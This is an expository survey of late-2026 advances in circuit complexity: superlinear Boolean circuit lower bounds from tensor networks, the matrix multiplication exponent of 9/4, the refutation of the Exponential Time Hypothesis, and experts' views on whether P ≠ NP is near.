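### Ingredients without a known Boolean equivalent

Long states are not a problem for algebraic circuits, because a proof can cut these circuits by degree. Nobody has found a comparable way to cut general Boolean circuits, where the identity x² = x mixes the degrees.

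In 2021, Robert Robere and Jeroen Zuiddam proved a closer Boolean analogue of Strassen's duality theorem. It applies to models in which copying a result adds to the complexity of a computation. In these models, the complexity per copy of computing one function many times on the same input equals the largest value that any measure in a certain family assigns to the function.

Aaron Potechin showed that for branching programs, which follow a path of tests on the input bits, every function of n bits has complexity only O(n) per copy if the number of copies is large enough. Measures of this kind therefore never give a superlinear bound for branching programs. For some tensors, by contrast, the complexity per copy stays high however many copies are combined.

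The November compression has no known equivalent for general Boolean circuits. If NP has small circuits, the polynomial hierarchy collapses, as in Kannan's proof, but this collapse removes quantifiers without keeping the size below a fixed power of n. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that the algebraic result supplies no technique for the full power of computation. The tensor methods have since given slightly superlinear lower bounds for Boolean circuits without using this compression.

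### Which theories can prove the bounds

Researchers also use logic to study proof methods. A theory of bounded arithmetic is a weak form of ordinary arithmetic that restricts reasoning to concepts from a chosen complexity class. If such a theory cannot prove a lower bound, then no combination of methods that can be formalized in the theory can prove it.

VNC² is a theory for reasoning with concepts that NC² circuits can compute, such as determinants and ranks. Garlík and colleagues showed that VNC² can prove that the permanent over finite fields has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits of constant depth. The original proof, by Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas, with a later version by Forbes, is a rank argument. It uses the fact that fractions cannot approximate 1/√2 too closely, which Garlík and colleagues reduced to the irrationality of √2, a fact VNC² can prove.

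A much weaker system, Polynomial Calculus Resolution, works with polynomials written out term by term. Over the two-element field, it has no polynomial-size proof of a superpolynomial circuit lower bound for any polynomial. Such a proof would yield a short proof that a matrix of rank above r is not a product of two matrices with inner dimension r, and no such short proof exists in this system.

These results predate the November proofs. Garlík and colleagues had also considered, before those proofs, the conjecture that VNC² cannot prove superpolynomial lower bounds for general algebraic circuits. If the conjecture is true, the November proofs must use some reasoning that cannot be carried out in VNC². Strassen's duality is a candidate, because it shows that a conversion exists without constructing it. If someone carries out one of the proofs inside VNC², the conjecture is false. The Lean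 versions do not show whether this is possible, since Lean's logic is far stronger than VNC².

The corresponding Boolean conjecture, due to Jan Krajíček and Razborov, is that Extended Frege has no polynomial-size proof of a superpolynomial circuit lower bound for any Boolean function. Extended Frege is a strong system for proving logical formulas in which a proof may introduce abbreviations. The November theorem gives no lower bound for Boolean circuits, so it does not contradict the conjecture.

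## Boolean circuit lower bounds from the tensor methods of 2026

In a general Boolean circuit, each gate may compute any function of two bits and feed any number of other gates. Until November 2026, the best lower bounds on the size of such circuits for any problem in NP were a small constant times the input length N. Tensor methods then gave a superlinear bound, though it exceeds N only by a factor of a power of log N.

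### Linear bounds and gate elimination

Almost every function of N bits needs about 2^N/N gates, because there are far too few small circuits to compute them all. Lower bounds for explicit functions grew slowly. Larry Stockmeyer and Wolfgang Paul proved 2.5N in the 1970s, and Norbert Blum proved 3N in 1984. More than thirty years later, Find, Golovnev, Hirsch and Kulikov proved slightly more than 3N, and in 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved 3.1N. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives the October 2026 record as Mishra and Santhanam's 3.5N. In November they raised it to about 4N, for a function in P.

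Most of these proofs use gate elimination, which means fixing an input bit in a smallest circuit for the function and counting the gates that become unnecessary. If the bit x feeds an AND gate, setting x = 0 makes that gate's output constant, so the gate can be removed and the gates it feeds can be simplified. An exclusive OR gate allows less simplification, because fixing x only turns its output into the other input or its negation. If every step removes at least c gates and leaves a function of the same kind, the circuit has at least about cN gates.

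*A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) applies the method to an NP-complete problem. 3-SAT asks whether a formula is satisfiable when each of its clauses joins three variables or negated variables by OR. In the paper's encoding, a formula has m = 2^w − 1 clauses over m variables, and each entry in a clause takes w bits for the variable's number and one for its sign. The input length N is therefore 3m(w + 1), or 558 bits for w = 5. Every bit can affect the answer, so any circuit trivially needs at least N − 1 gates. Yianni and Allahyar raised this lower bound to (17/7)N, about 2.43N, apart from lower-order terms.

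The proof first fixes some of the bits so that the formula evaluates many copies of a simpler test. A clause that contains "NOT x" three times forces x to be false. For example, suppose that w = 5, that one such clause forces variable 16 to be false, and that each entry of the other 30 clauses is one of the variables 16 to 19, chosen by two free bits. The formula is then satisfiable exactly when none of these 30 clauses contains variable 16 three times. The actual proof uses a more complicated test, which stays sensitive to its remaining bits after many others have been fixed, and it leaves nearly all N bits free.

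The count then gives weight 7 to each exclusive OR gate (or its negation) and weight 4 to every other gate that depends on both its inputs. It also subtracts up to two credits per input, depending on which gates the input feeds. Some free bit can always be fixed to a value that lowers the total by at least 14, so the total for L free bits is at least about 14L. The function also has degree L as a polynomial over the two-element field, so it needs at least L − 1 gates of weight 4. Raising their weight to 7 adds at least 3(L − 1), so seven times the number of gates is at least about 17L.

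The 4N bound does not carry over to 3-SAT, because translating a function into a formula can lengthen the input. If t bits become N = t² bits, a bound of 4t gates is only 4√N in terms of the new length. Even without this loss, gate elimination in these proofs gives only a constant times N, because each step accounts for a constant number of gates.

Larger bounds had been conditional. In 2019 Afshani, Freksen, Kamma and Larsen assumed a conjecture about sending data through networks and derived a lower bound of order N log N for circuits that multiply two N-bit numbers. Their bound applies to circuits in which each gate feeds only a limited number of others. Zhou notes that two papers refuted the conjecture in October 2026.

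### Exact networks

The new bounds come from a representation of Boolean functions that OpenAI introduced in its work on matrix multiplication. An exact network consists of vertices joined by wires, each carrying a bit. Every vertex has a table that gives a number from a finite field for each combination of bits on its wires. Some wires lead outside the network and carry the input bits. The contraction of the network is the product of the table entries at all vertices, summed over all settings of the internal wires. The network represents a function f if the contraction equals f(x) for every input x. In Zhou's version, each vertex has at most three wires, and the volume of the network is its total number of vertices and wires.

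A Boolean circuit can be converted into such a network gate by gate, much as it can be converted into a sum in VNP. The table for an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c has the entry 1 if c = ab and 0 otherwise. Where a bit feeds several gates, small tables that require equal bits copy it, and a final table requires the circuit's output to be 1. As in the VNP sum, only one setting of the internal wires is consistent with all the gates, so the contraction is f(x). Each gate adds a fixed number of vertices and wires, so a circuit with s gates on N input bits gives a network of volume O(s + N). A lower bound on volume therefore gives a lower bound on the number of gates.

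This avoids the gap between polynomials and functions, because the network represents the function's table of values. Written as a tensor, the table has two variables for each input bit, one for each possible value. Every term contains exactly one of each bit's two variables, so no variable is squared and the rule x² = x never applies.

The disadvantage is that lower bounds are harder to prove for networks than for circuits, because networks can do more. A network can sum over exponentially many settings of its internal wires without extra volume, and no Boolean gate does that.

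### A superlinear bound for list distinctness

The hard function takes a list of 2^w words, each of 2w bits, and outputs 1 if no word occurs twice. Its input length is N = 2w·2^w bits. In *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, a manuscript of 24 November, OpenAI proved that every exact network for this function over the two-element field has volume greater than N·w^η, for some constant η > 0 and all large w.

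Comparing ranks across a single cut of the network could not have proved this. If k wires cross the cut, the rank across it is at most 2ᵏ. But one side has at most half of the N input bits, so the rank is at most 2^(N/2), and the resulting lower bound is never more than N/2 wires.

On 25 November Daniel Weis pointed out that list distinctness therefore needs circuits with at least order N(log N)^η gates. A circuit with s gates gives a network of volume O(s + N), so s is at least of order N·w^η, and w is about log N. Padding the input with bits that don't affect the output extends the bound to all large input lengths, because N grows by a factor of only slightly more than 2 from one value of w to the next.

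List distinctness is an easy problem, since a constant-depth circuit whose AND and OR gates take any number of inputs can compare all pairs of words at once. A circuit of two-input gates can sort the list and compare neighbours with order N log N gates, so no lower bound for this function can exceed that order. The proof gives no value for η. If η were 0.01, the factor (log N)^η would reach 10 only at N = 2^(10^100).

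Still, the theorem rules out linear-size circuits of any depth for a problem in P. No earlier result had done this even for circuits of depth O(log N), which Valiant set as a goal in the 1970s. He had shown that any function with linear-size circuits of logarithmic depth also has depth-three circuits of size 2^O(N/log log N), whose AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. In October 2026, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* still described a larger depth-three lower bound as a way to obtain the first superlinear bound for logarithmic depth. Weis's result gives the superlinear bound without a larger depth-three bound. List distinctness itself has polynomial-size circuits of depth three, which check that every two words differ in some bit.

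Weis was the first to state that OpenAI's lower bound on networks implies a superlinear circuit bound for a problem in P, and he extended the bound to sorting, counting distinct elements and deciding whether a graph has a cycle. Kannan had already proved superlinear bounds in 1982, but for problems in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. OpenAI had also obtained one in October 2026 for a problem in the much larger class E^NP, which allows exponential time and questions to an NP oracle.

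The theorem implies little about running time or depth. A multitape Turing machine that runs in time t has circuits of size O(t log t), so the bound does not rule out linear running time. A circuit of depth D with one output has at most 2^D − 1 gates, so the depth must be at least log N + η·log log N − O(1), which is barely more than the depth needed to read the input.

### From lists to satisfiability

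Zhou extended the bound to satisfiability through a matching problem. The input is an array with an h-bit value at each of n = 2ʰ addresses, and a list of n records, each with an address and a value. The answer is 1 if the records list the contents of the array in some order, with every address appearing once.

Two networks for this matching problem and a circuit with order nh gates can be combined into a network for list distinctness. Each word of 2h bits is split into two halves, and internal wires carry a sorted copy of the list and, for every word, a position in that copy. One network checks that the first halves match, the other checks that the second halves match, and the circuit checks that the copy is strictly increasing. Exactly one setting of these wires passes all the checks if the words are distinct, and none does if a word is repeated. The lower bound for list distinctness therefore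 implies that networks for the matching problem need volume at least of order n·h^(1+η).

The matching problem then turns into satisfiability for formulas whose clauses each contain a single variable or its negation. Such a formula is a list of variables that have to be true and variables that have to be false, and it is satisfiable unless some variable is on both lists. Zhou constructs it as follows:

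1. For every record with address j and value x, the variable named (j, x) has to be true.
2. Every address j has an extra bit zⱼ. If zⱼ = 1, the variable named by j and the array's value at j has to be false.
3. If zⱼ = 0, a dummy variable that appears nowhere else has to be false instead.

If the records include the array's entry at j, the formula can be satisfiable only with zⱼ = 0. If that entry is missing, both values of zⱼ are allowed. So if m entries are missing, exactly 2ᵐ choices of z make the formula satisfiable. This number is odd exactly when m = 0, in which case the records match the array. A network over the two-element field can compute this parity with a single copy of the satisfiability circuit, because z can stay on internal wires. The satisfiability circuit therefore needs order N(log N)^η gates, for a possibly different constant η.

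In this encoding, a formula has 2^(h+1) clauses, each with one sign bit and a name of 2h + 1 bits. For h = 10, there are 2,048 clauses and N is 45,056. Writing each entry three times turns the formulas into 3-SAT instances and triples the length. Each formula in the construction fixes every variable it mentions, so it has at most one satisfying assignment. The bound therefore also holds for circuits that only have to be correct on formulas with this property.

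Sorting the names solves all these instances, so the bound reflects the work of matching names in a list, not the difficulty of finding an assignment. It also depends on the encoding. With m clauses, Zhou's names allow about m²/2 variables, while Yianni and Allahyar's numbers allow m. A conversion could erase the gain if it lengthened the input by more than a constant factor, as polynomial-time translations between NP-complete problems often do.

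### How far exact networks can go

Lower bounds on network volume cannot show that NP lies outside P/poly, because every problem in NP has exact networks of polynomial volume. A fixed list of Valiant and Vazirani's random filters turns an NP question into a combination of polynomially many questions about whether the number of proofs that pass a filter is odd. A network over the two-element field answers each of these by summing over all proofs on its internal wires, and it can combine the answers in the same way. A superpolynomial bound for an NP problem would need a measure that stays small for Boolean circuits but not for networks with such sums. The polynomial upper bound does not rule out a volume lower bound of N^(1+ε), Zhou's intermediate target.

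The geometric tensor methods already give larger bounds for more restricted circuits. Zhou reports a result by Tejasvi Singh Tomar on linear circuits, whose gates compute linear combinations of their inputs. For certain N × N matrices, a linear circuit that multiplies the matrix by a vector needs about N^1.207 wires at depth 2 and about N^1.079 at depth 3. Tomar also proved exponential lower bounds for two-layer circuits that compute the parity of x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ. In these circuits, the lower gates compare weighted sums of bits with a threshold, and the output gate adds their results, exactly or modulo a fixed prime. Neither result implies a bound of similar size for general circuits.

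### The matrix multiplication exponent

The matrix multiplication exponent ω is the smallest number such that, for every ε > 0 and all large enough q, q^(ω+ε) additions and multiplications are enough to multiply two q × q matrices. The method taught in schools gives 3, and Strassen lowered this to about 2.81 in 1969. By August 2026 the upper bound was 2.371177. OpenAI reduced it to 2.258 in September and to 9/4 in October. Shpilka (2026) explains the 9/4 method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Many researchers had conjectured that ω is 2, but on 24 November OpenAI proved in a preprint that it is exactly 9/4 over every field. Maier (2026) describes the preprint in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

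The lower bound assigns each tensor a weight, using distances on a tripod whose three arms have length 1 and meet at a point. The trace of the product ABC has three blocks of variables, one at the tip of each arm, and every two blocks share an index that takes q values. The logarithm of a shared index's weight is proportional to the distance between its two blocks, which is 2 along the arms, so the three indices together contribute 6. A bit shared by all three blocks contributes 8/3 before scaling. This contribution has to be scaled to 1 on the base-2 logarithmic scale, because the diagonal tensor of size 2 has weight 2. Dividing 6 by 8/3 gives 9/4, so the trace has weight q^(9/4), and its asymptotic rank is at least that large.

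For any triangle in a flat plane, the shared bit has a value of half the perimeter, so the same calculation gives an exponent of only 2. On the tripod, half the total distance is 3, but the shared bit has a lower value of 8/3, which raises the exponent above 2.

This theorem counts additions and multiplications. It is open whether Boolean circuits also need about q^(9/4) gates. For matrices of bits, the trace of ABC modulo 2 has N = 3q² input bits, so q^(9/4) gates would be of order N^(9/8), and a proof would reach the target of N^(1+ε). Such a proof could not come from a lower bound on exact networks, because this function has exact networks of linear volume. Their internal wires carry the binary digits of three indices i, j and k, and three circuits, each with order q² gates, look up the entries aᵢⱼ, bⱼₖ and cₖᵢ. Multiplying these entries and summing over all values of the internal wires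 gives the trace.

### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed

Tensor networks also led to faster algorithms. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) stated that, for some c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in fewer than about 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. Its algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, and the paper includes a proof in Lean.

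Both refutations concern the contraction of a tensor network built from the formula. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) gives a version of the construction. Each variable and each clause becomes a vertex, and a wire joins each variable to the clauses that contain it. A variable's table is 1 if all its wires carry the same bit and 0 otherwise. A clause's table is 1 if the bits on its wires satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. The contraction therefore equals the number of satisfying assignments, which is 4 for (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR z). The construction splits a variable that occurs in very many clauses over several vertices that must agree. With n variables, the count is at most 2ⁿ, so the algorithm can do its arithmetic modulo 2^(n+1).

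Adding up all settings of the wires one by one would take exponential time. In Zhou's derivation of a faster algorithm, the network has M wires, where M is at most a constant times n. The algorithm divides the vertices into r groups so that at most about 4M/r² wires join any two groups, and treats all the wires between two groups as a single label. The contraction then has the form of the sums over labelled complete graphs from which Zhou derived VP ≠ VNP. If each label has q values, trying all labellings takes q^(r(r−1)/2) steps, but such sums have circuits of size about q^κ, with κ of order r²/√(log r). With q = 2^(4M/r²), the exponent of 2 in the running time falls to order M/√(log r), plus about 2M/r from the grouping. This total is below any fixed multiple of n once r is large enough.

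The same family of sums therefore has circuits small enough to refute ETH but too large for VP to equal VNP. The circuits stay small by reusing intermediate results and cancelling terms with opposite signs.

OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^O(n/√(log n)) steps, up to a polynomial factor, on formulas with at most a constant times n clauses. For any ε > 0, a 2001 lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane replaces a formula with more clauses by at most 2^(εn) of these sparse formulas, and the original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of them is. Running the algorithm on each sparse formula therefore decides the original fast enough to refute ETH.

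The algorithm has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its fastest version does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. He also found that the Lean statement correctly expresses a weaker bound that is still subexponential.

The consequences are larger for complexity theory, where researchers had derived many lower bounds from ETH or its stronger form, SETH, which concerns clauses of any fixed length. Both hypotheses are false, so the derivations no longer support those bounds. Researchers also used related methods to refute similar hypotheses about cliques. For large fixed k, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir count the cliques of k points in a graph of q points in time q^((ω/3−c)k) for some c > 0, faster than the conjectured limit of about q^(ωk/3). P ≠ NP is unaffected,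 because 2^(n/√(log n)) grows faster than every polynomial.

### How a faster algorithm gives a lower bound

In 2015 Hamid Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola showed that if ETH is false, some problem in E^NP has no linear-size circuits. The premise is now a theorem, so the conclusion is too. The argument extends Ryan Williams's method of turning algorithms into circuit lower bounds and runs by contradiction:

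1. By the hierarchy theorem for nondeterministic time, some problem has a nondeterministic algorithm that runs in time 2^N but none that runs in time 2^(N/2).
2. For each input, a 3-SAT formula with about 2^N clauses, up to a polynomial factor, expresses that the first algorithm accepts. Jahanjou, Miles and Viola made the formula so regular that a circuit with order N gates computes any clause from its number.
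3. Finding the alphabetically first satisfying assignment of this formula is a task for E^NP. If all problems in E^NP had linear-size circuits, a circuit with order N gates could output the value of any variable in that assignment.
4. A faster nondeterministic algorithm guesses this circuit. It joins the guess to the circuit for the clauses, so that the combined circuit outputs 1 for the number of any clause that the guessed assignment violates.
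5. The guess is correct if the combined circuit never outputs 1. This is a satisfiability question about order N gates, which translates into a sparse formula with order N variables. The new algorithms answer it in time 2^o(N), which contradicts the hierarchy theorem.

The running time also determines the size of the bound. For circuits with s gates, the last step takes time 2^O(s/√(log s)), which stays below 2^(N/2) as long as s is at most a small constant times N√(log N). Some problem in E^NP therefore needs on the order of N√(log N) gates for infinitely many input lengths, which is the bound OpenAI stated in October. The table compares it with the other bounds of 2026.

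| Problem | Gates needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, m clauses over m variables | (17/7)N − o(N) | Yianni and Allahyar |
| A function in P | 4N − O(log N) | Mishra and Santhanam |
| A problem in E^NP, infinitely many N | order N√(log N) | OpenAI |
| List distinctness, in P | order N(log N)^η | Weis, from OpenAI's theorem |
| 3-SAT with longer variable names | order N(log N)^η | Zhou |

None of these bounds reaches order N log N, which Chukhin and colleagues pose as an open problem.

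### The hypothesis that survives

The new algorithms are still consistent with a weaker hypothesis, Weak ETH, which states that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n^(1−ε)), up to a polynomial factor, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. They are not that fast, because they divide the exponent n only by about √(log n). A group at MIT showed that Weak ETH is equivalent to the older Satisfiability Hypothesis of Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt.

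Refuting Weak ETH as well would strengthen the bound for E^NP. If sparse 3-SAT had a 2^O(√n)-time algorithm, the argument of Jahanjou, Miles and Viola would give a problem in E^NP that needs order N² gates for infinitely many input lengths.

Zhou's bounds for algebraic circuits computing the sums over labelled complete graphs place the exponent between order √k and order k/√(log k). Zhou and OpenAI's manuscripts together show that, in characteristic zero, Weak ETH would put the exponent at the upper end of this range. As in Bürgisser's transfer theorem, the hardness of Boolean problems implies the hardness of polynomials.

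## Which Boolean questions now look nearer, and what experts expect

Several weaker lower bounds remain open between the superlinear bound for list distinctness and a proof of P ≠ NP. In rough order of difficulty, they are a bound of N^(1+ε) for an explicit function of N bits, a Boolean bound for matrix multiplication, bounds for the permanent against shallow circuits, and NEXP outside P/poly. The order is a matter of judgement, since proving a later result would not necessarily settle the earlier ones. For example, nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that NEXP is outside P/poly.

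### A bound of N^(1+ε)

Zhou suggests two ways to prove an N^(1+ε) lower bound for a problem in NP. One is to extend the tensor methods to the table of values of an arbitrary Boolean function. The other is to find a form of Strassen's duality for polynomials in which x² counts as x. The first approach has worked once, for list distinctness, but sorting solves that problem with order N log N gates, so a larger bound needs a different function.

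Choosing one is difficult because exact networks can sum over their internal wires without adding volume. For example, a network over the three-element field can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix of bits modulo 3. It carries a second matrix e on its internal wires and uses a running bit along each row and column to check that e is a permutation matrix. Summing over e gives the permanent with volume of order n², which is linear in the input length. So, at least over this field, the method cannot use the permanent, which is the function closest to the November theorem.

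The choice matters for another reason. For some functions, a bound of N^(1+ε) would already prove P ≠ NP, as Dylan McKay, Cody Murray and Ryan Williams showed in 2019. Consider the problem of finding a circuit with at most n² gates that produces a given table of N = 2ⁿ values, or reporting that there is none. For n = 20, the table has about a million entries and the circuit at most 400 gates. If NP had polynomial-size circuits, the following method would solve the problem cheaply:

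1. Treat each entry of the table as a block of its own, with a constant circuit that produces it.
2. Merge neighbouring blocks in pairs. Given a circuit for each block, look for a single circuit with at most n² gates that agrees with both. If none exists, no such circuit fits the whole table.
3. Repeat until one block is left.

Each merge requires deciding whether some circuit is right at every position in the two blocks. This question has two quantifiers and a description of length polynomial in n. If NP were in P/poly, then by the Karp-Lipton theorem a circuit of size polynomial in n could answer it and find the circuit. There are N − 1 merges, so the total circuit size would be N times a power of log N. A lower bound of N^(1+ε) for this problem would therefore place NP outside P/poly.

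Exact networks cannot give that bound for the yes-or-no version of the problem. A network can carry the description of a small circuit on its internal wires and check it against all N entries. Only 2^O(n² log n) tables have such a circuit, so a polylogarithmic number of Valiant–Vazirani filters are enough for all of them. The volume is again only N times a power of log N.

### Matrix multiplication on bits

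On 29 November, William Gasarch described OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow. Any arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices uses at least n^2.25/2 multiplications and divisions in total. For n = 10,000 this is 500 million, five times the number of entries in the product. Gasarch notes that there is no such theorem for Boolean circuits. A Boolean version would also reach the previous target, with ε = 1/8.

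The missing step concerns terms of high degree. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of terms of degree 2, so in an algebraic circuit one can keep only the parts of degree 0, 1 and 2 at every gate. If g and h have parts g₀, g₁, g₂ and h₀, h₁, h₂, the quadratic part of their product is

g₀h₂ + g₁h₁ + g₂h₀.

Since g₀ and h₀ are constants, only g₁h₁ requires multiplying two non-constant expressions, both of them linear. This is why bounds on tensor rank apply to all arithmetic circuits for the problem. On bits, however, xy times x equals xy, so a product of degree 3 can contribute to the quadratic part. A Boolean proof would have to show that such contributions never save much.

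Roland Mirwald and Claus-Peter Schnorr proved in 1992 that, when exclusive ORs are not counted, a circuit computing one or two quadratic expressions over the two-element field saves no AND gates by letting some of them use the results of others. The product of two n × n matrices consists of n² such expressions, so a natural next step would be to extend the result to many expressions at once.

Gasarch reports that "the good money" is on Boolean circuits also needing order n^2.25 gates, with a proof a long way off. Earlier expectations about optimal algorithms are a poor guide. Many researchers expected the matrix multiplication exponent to be 2, but it is 9/4. The Fourier transform, in contrast, turned out to need fewer operations than expected. The fast Fourier transform, which uses order N log N operations, had been the best known method since the 1960s. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY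 SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November that the optimal number of linear gates is N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)).

### The permanent against shallow circuits

A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its input bits reaches a given value. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent has no polynomial-size, constant-depth threshold circuits that a very fast algorithm can describe. Koiran and Perifel extended this in 2009 to depths that grow more slowly than log log n. Both proofs rely on hierarchy theorems, so they apply only when such an algorithm exists, and nonuniform circuits need not have one.

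Much less is known about nonuniform circuits. If the permanent lay outside this class, NEXP would too, and even that weaker statement was still open in 2025. Tomar's exponential bounds for two-layer circuits apply only when the output gate adds the results of the lower gates. For circuits whose output gate may itself be a threshold gate, Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams proved a lower bound of only about n^(3/2) gates for an explicit function in 2016.

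Three layers of threshold gates are enough to compute Tomar's function, x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ modulo 2, with only 2n + 1 gates. The first layer computes the n products. The second has a gate for each k from 1 to n that tests whether at least k products are 1. The third is a single gate that adds these results with alternating signs, which gives 1 if the number of products equal to 1 is odd and 0 if it is even. A bound for greater depth therefore needs both another function and a measure that remains small after several layers of threshold gates.

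Tomar's bounds for linear circuits show how quickly the present method weakens with depth. For certain N × N matrices, a circuit of fixed depth d needs about N^E wires, where

E = (1 + √((d − 1)² + 1))/d.

The exponent E falls to 1.025 at depth 5 and 1.006 at depth 10. For large depth d, it exceeds 1 by about 1/(2d²). Even if the formula held for growing depth, the gain over N would shrink to a constant factor at depth √(log N).

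The next step after constant depth is logarithmic depth. Circuits of logarithmic depth are equivalent to polynomial-size formulas, which never reuse a result. For decades the best lower bound on formula size for an explicit function was Johan Håstad's 1998 bound of nearly n³, for formulas with AND, OR and NOT.

Another approach, Valiant's, starts from lower bounds for depth-three circuits. In 2026 OpenAI proved a bound of 2^ω(√n) for such circuits, where ω(√n) grows faster than every multiple of √n. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, this bound was the first to go beyond Håstad's method after four decades. Valiant's argument requires an exponent that grows faster than n/log log n. For n = 65,536, √n is 256 and n/log log n is 16,384. No function needs more than about 2ⁿ gates at depth three, so even the best possible depth-three bound would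 let this argument exclude only about n·log log n gates at logarithmic depth. The bound for list distinctness already grows faster than n·log log n.

The November theorem comes closest to a Boolean result at logarithmic depth. Translating a Boolean circuit of depth c·log n gate by gate gives a polynomial of degree at most nᶜ, which keeps the family in VP. Proving that no family in VP over the three-element field agrees with the permanent on all 0/1 matrices would therefore show that circuits of logarithmic depth cannot compute the permanent modulo 3. The November theorem rules out only the permanent polynomial itself. The other candidates have polynomial degree, which makes the problem more tractable than the same question for general Boolean circuits, but nobody knows how to rule them all out.

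### NEXP outside P/poly

Algorithms may offer a better way to prove lower bounds for NEXP than the algebraic theorem does. In 2010 Ryan Williams showed that NEXP lies outside P/poly if, for every k, some algorithm decides satisfiability for circuits with n inputs and nᵏ gates slightly faster than exhaustive search, in time at most 2ⁿ divided by a function that grows faster than every polynomial. An equally fast algorithm that only distinguishes circuits that never output 1 from circuits that output 1 on at least half of all inputs would also suffice. Trying a few random inputs does this quickly, but the algorithm must work without randomness. Williams used this method to prove his bound for NEXP against ACC⁰, and in 2018 he and Murray extended the bound to problems with nondeterministic quasipolynomial-time algorithms.

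The 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT do not yet meet Williams's condition. Translating a circuit into a formula adds a variable for each gate, so the algorithms beat exhaustive search only for circuits with at most about n√(log n) gates, as in the argument for E^NP.

An algorithm that decided 3-SAT with s variables in time 2^(s^δ) would handle circuits with up to about n^(1/δ) gates. Covering every polynomial size this way would require such an algorithm for every δ > 0, which would go well beyond refuting Weak ETH, though it would not by itself prove P = NP. The missing step is to find an algorithm that works on the circuit directly, without a variable for each gate, which could need to save far less time.

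### P ≠ NP

A superpolynomial version of Zhou's first target would prove P ≠ NP, but there is no intermediate bound to build on. The circuit bounds for satisfiability exceed the input length only by a power of its logarithm. Bounds for ordinary algorithms are similarly weak. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), Fortnow advised people trying to solve P versus NP in June to start by proving that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm, and said they would fail at that too.

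His explanation on Computational Complexity is that we do not understand computation well enough. A proof would have to show, for example, that no choice of weights makes an efficient neural network solve the clique problem, and theorists cannot yet explain why neural networks work as well as they do.

### Is P ≠ NP true?

Most experts believe P ≠ NP. In Gasarch's polls of theorists, the share who held this view rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that it was still the majority view after the November proofs. Fortnow finds it implausible that an algorithm could efficiently find a solution in a mostly unstructured space, as P = NP would require.

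Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The first change is surprisingly small. P = NP would make the hypothesis false, so its refutation should count in favour of P = NP. A fall to 95% fits someone who already thought the hypothesis had about a 59% chance of being false even if P ≠ NP. If they had put that chance at 10%, their confidence would fall to about 76%. This calculation overstates the effect, because the new algorithms are barely faster than exponential and P = NP would allow far faster ones. Aaronson's figures are probably best read as a rough statement of strong belief.

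Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, drew evidence for P ≠ NP from a proof in his own field. In October OpenAI's model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain L-functions, do not exist. The proof took eight pages, and Ben Green of Oxford reduced it to five. Lichtman said that such proofs strongly suggest P ≠ NP, since experts can check them in hours but had failed to find them for decades.

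Finding short formal proofs is an NP problem. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. But one proof that people missed is weak evidence about P versus NP, because that question concerns how the running time of the best algorithm grows, and a machine did find this proof. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that many open problems turn out to be obvious relative to AI.

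### Is a proof near?

Someone can be almost certain that P ≠ NP and still expect no proof for centuries. Fortnow is close to that position. He wrote on 3 December that he would not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", though he would be happy to be wrong. He compares applying language models to the problem with having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. 张, citing New Scientist, reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods. In the same report, Tom Gur calls the November results powerful tools for studying computational difficulty but says their scope needs further study. On 3 December, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the question of whether VP ≠ VNP has any implications for P versus NP as still open.

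On 24 November, Aaronson declined to guess whether a proof of P ≠ NP would come the next day or in a year. OpenAI then released its lower bound for matrix multiplication, and on 25 November he wrote that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". He had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 on the matrix multiplication exponent to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

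The surprise is good evidence that experts misjudge which problems are hard, and that AI systems can find methods nobody anticipated. It is weaker evidence about P versus NP, because the matrix multiplication bound is algebraic and its Boolean version is still open. A lower bound of N^(1+ε) for general Boolean circuits would be better evidence that the new methods are making progress toward resolving P versus NP.

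Successes also attract more attention than failures. OpenAI's release of 6 October solved 372 open problems, but Fortnow pointed out in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this was under 10% of the problems given to the system, which implies it tried more than 3,700. He thought none of the solutions brought P versus NP any closer.

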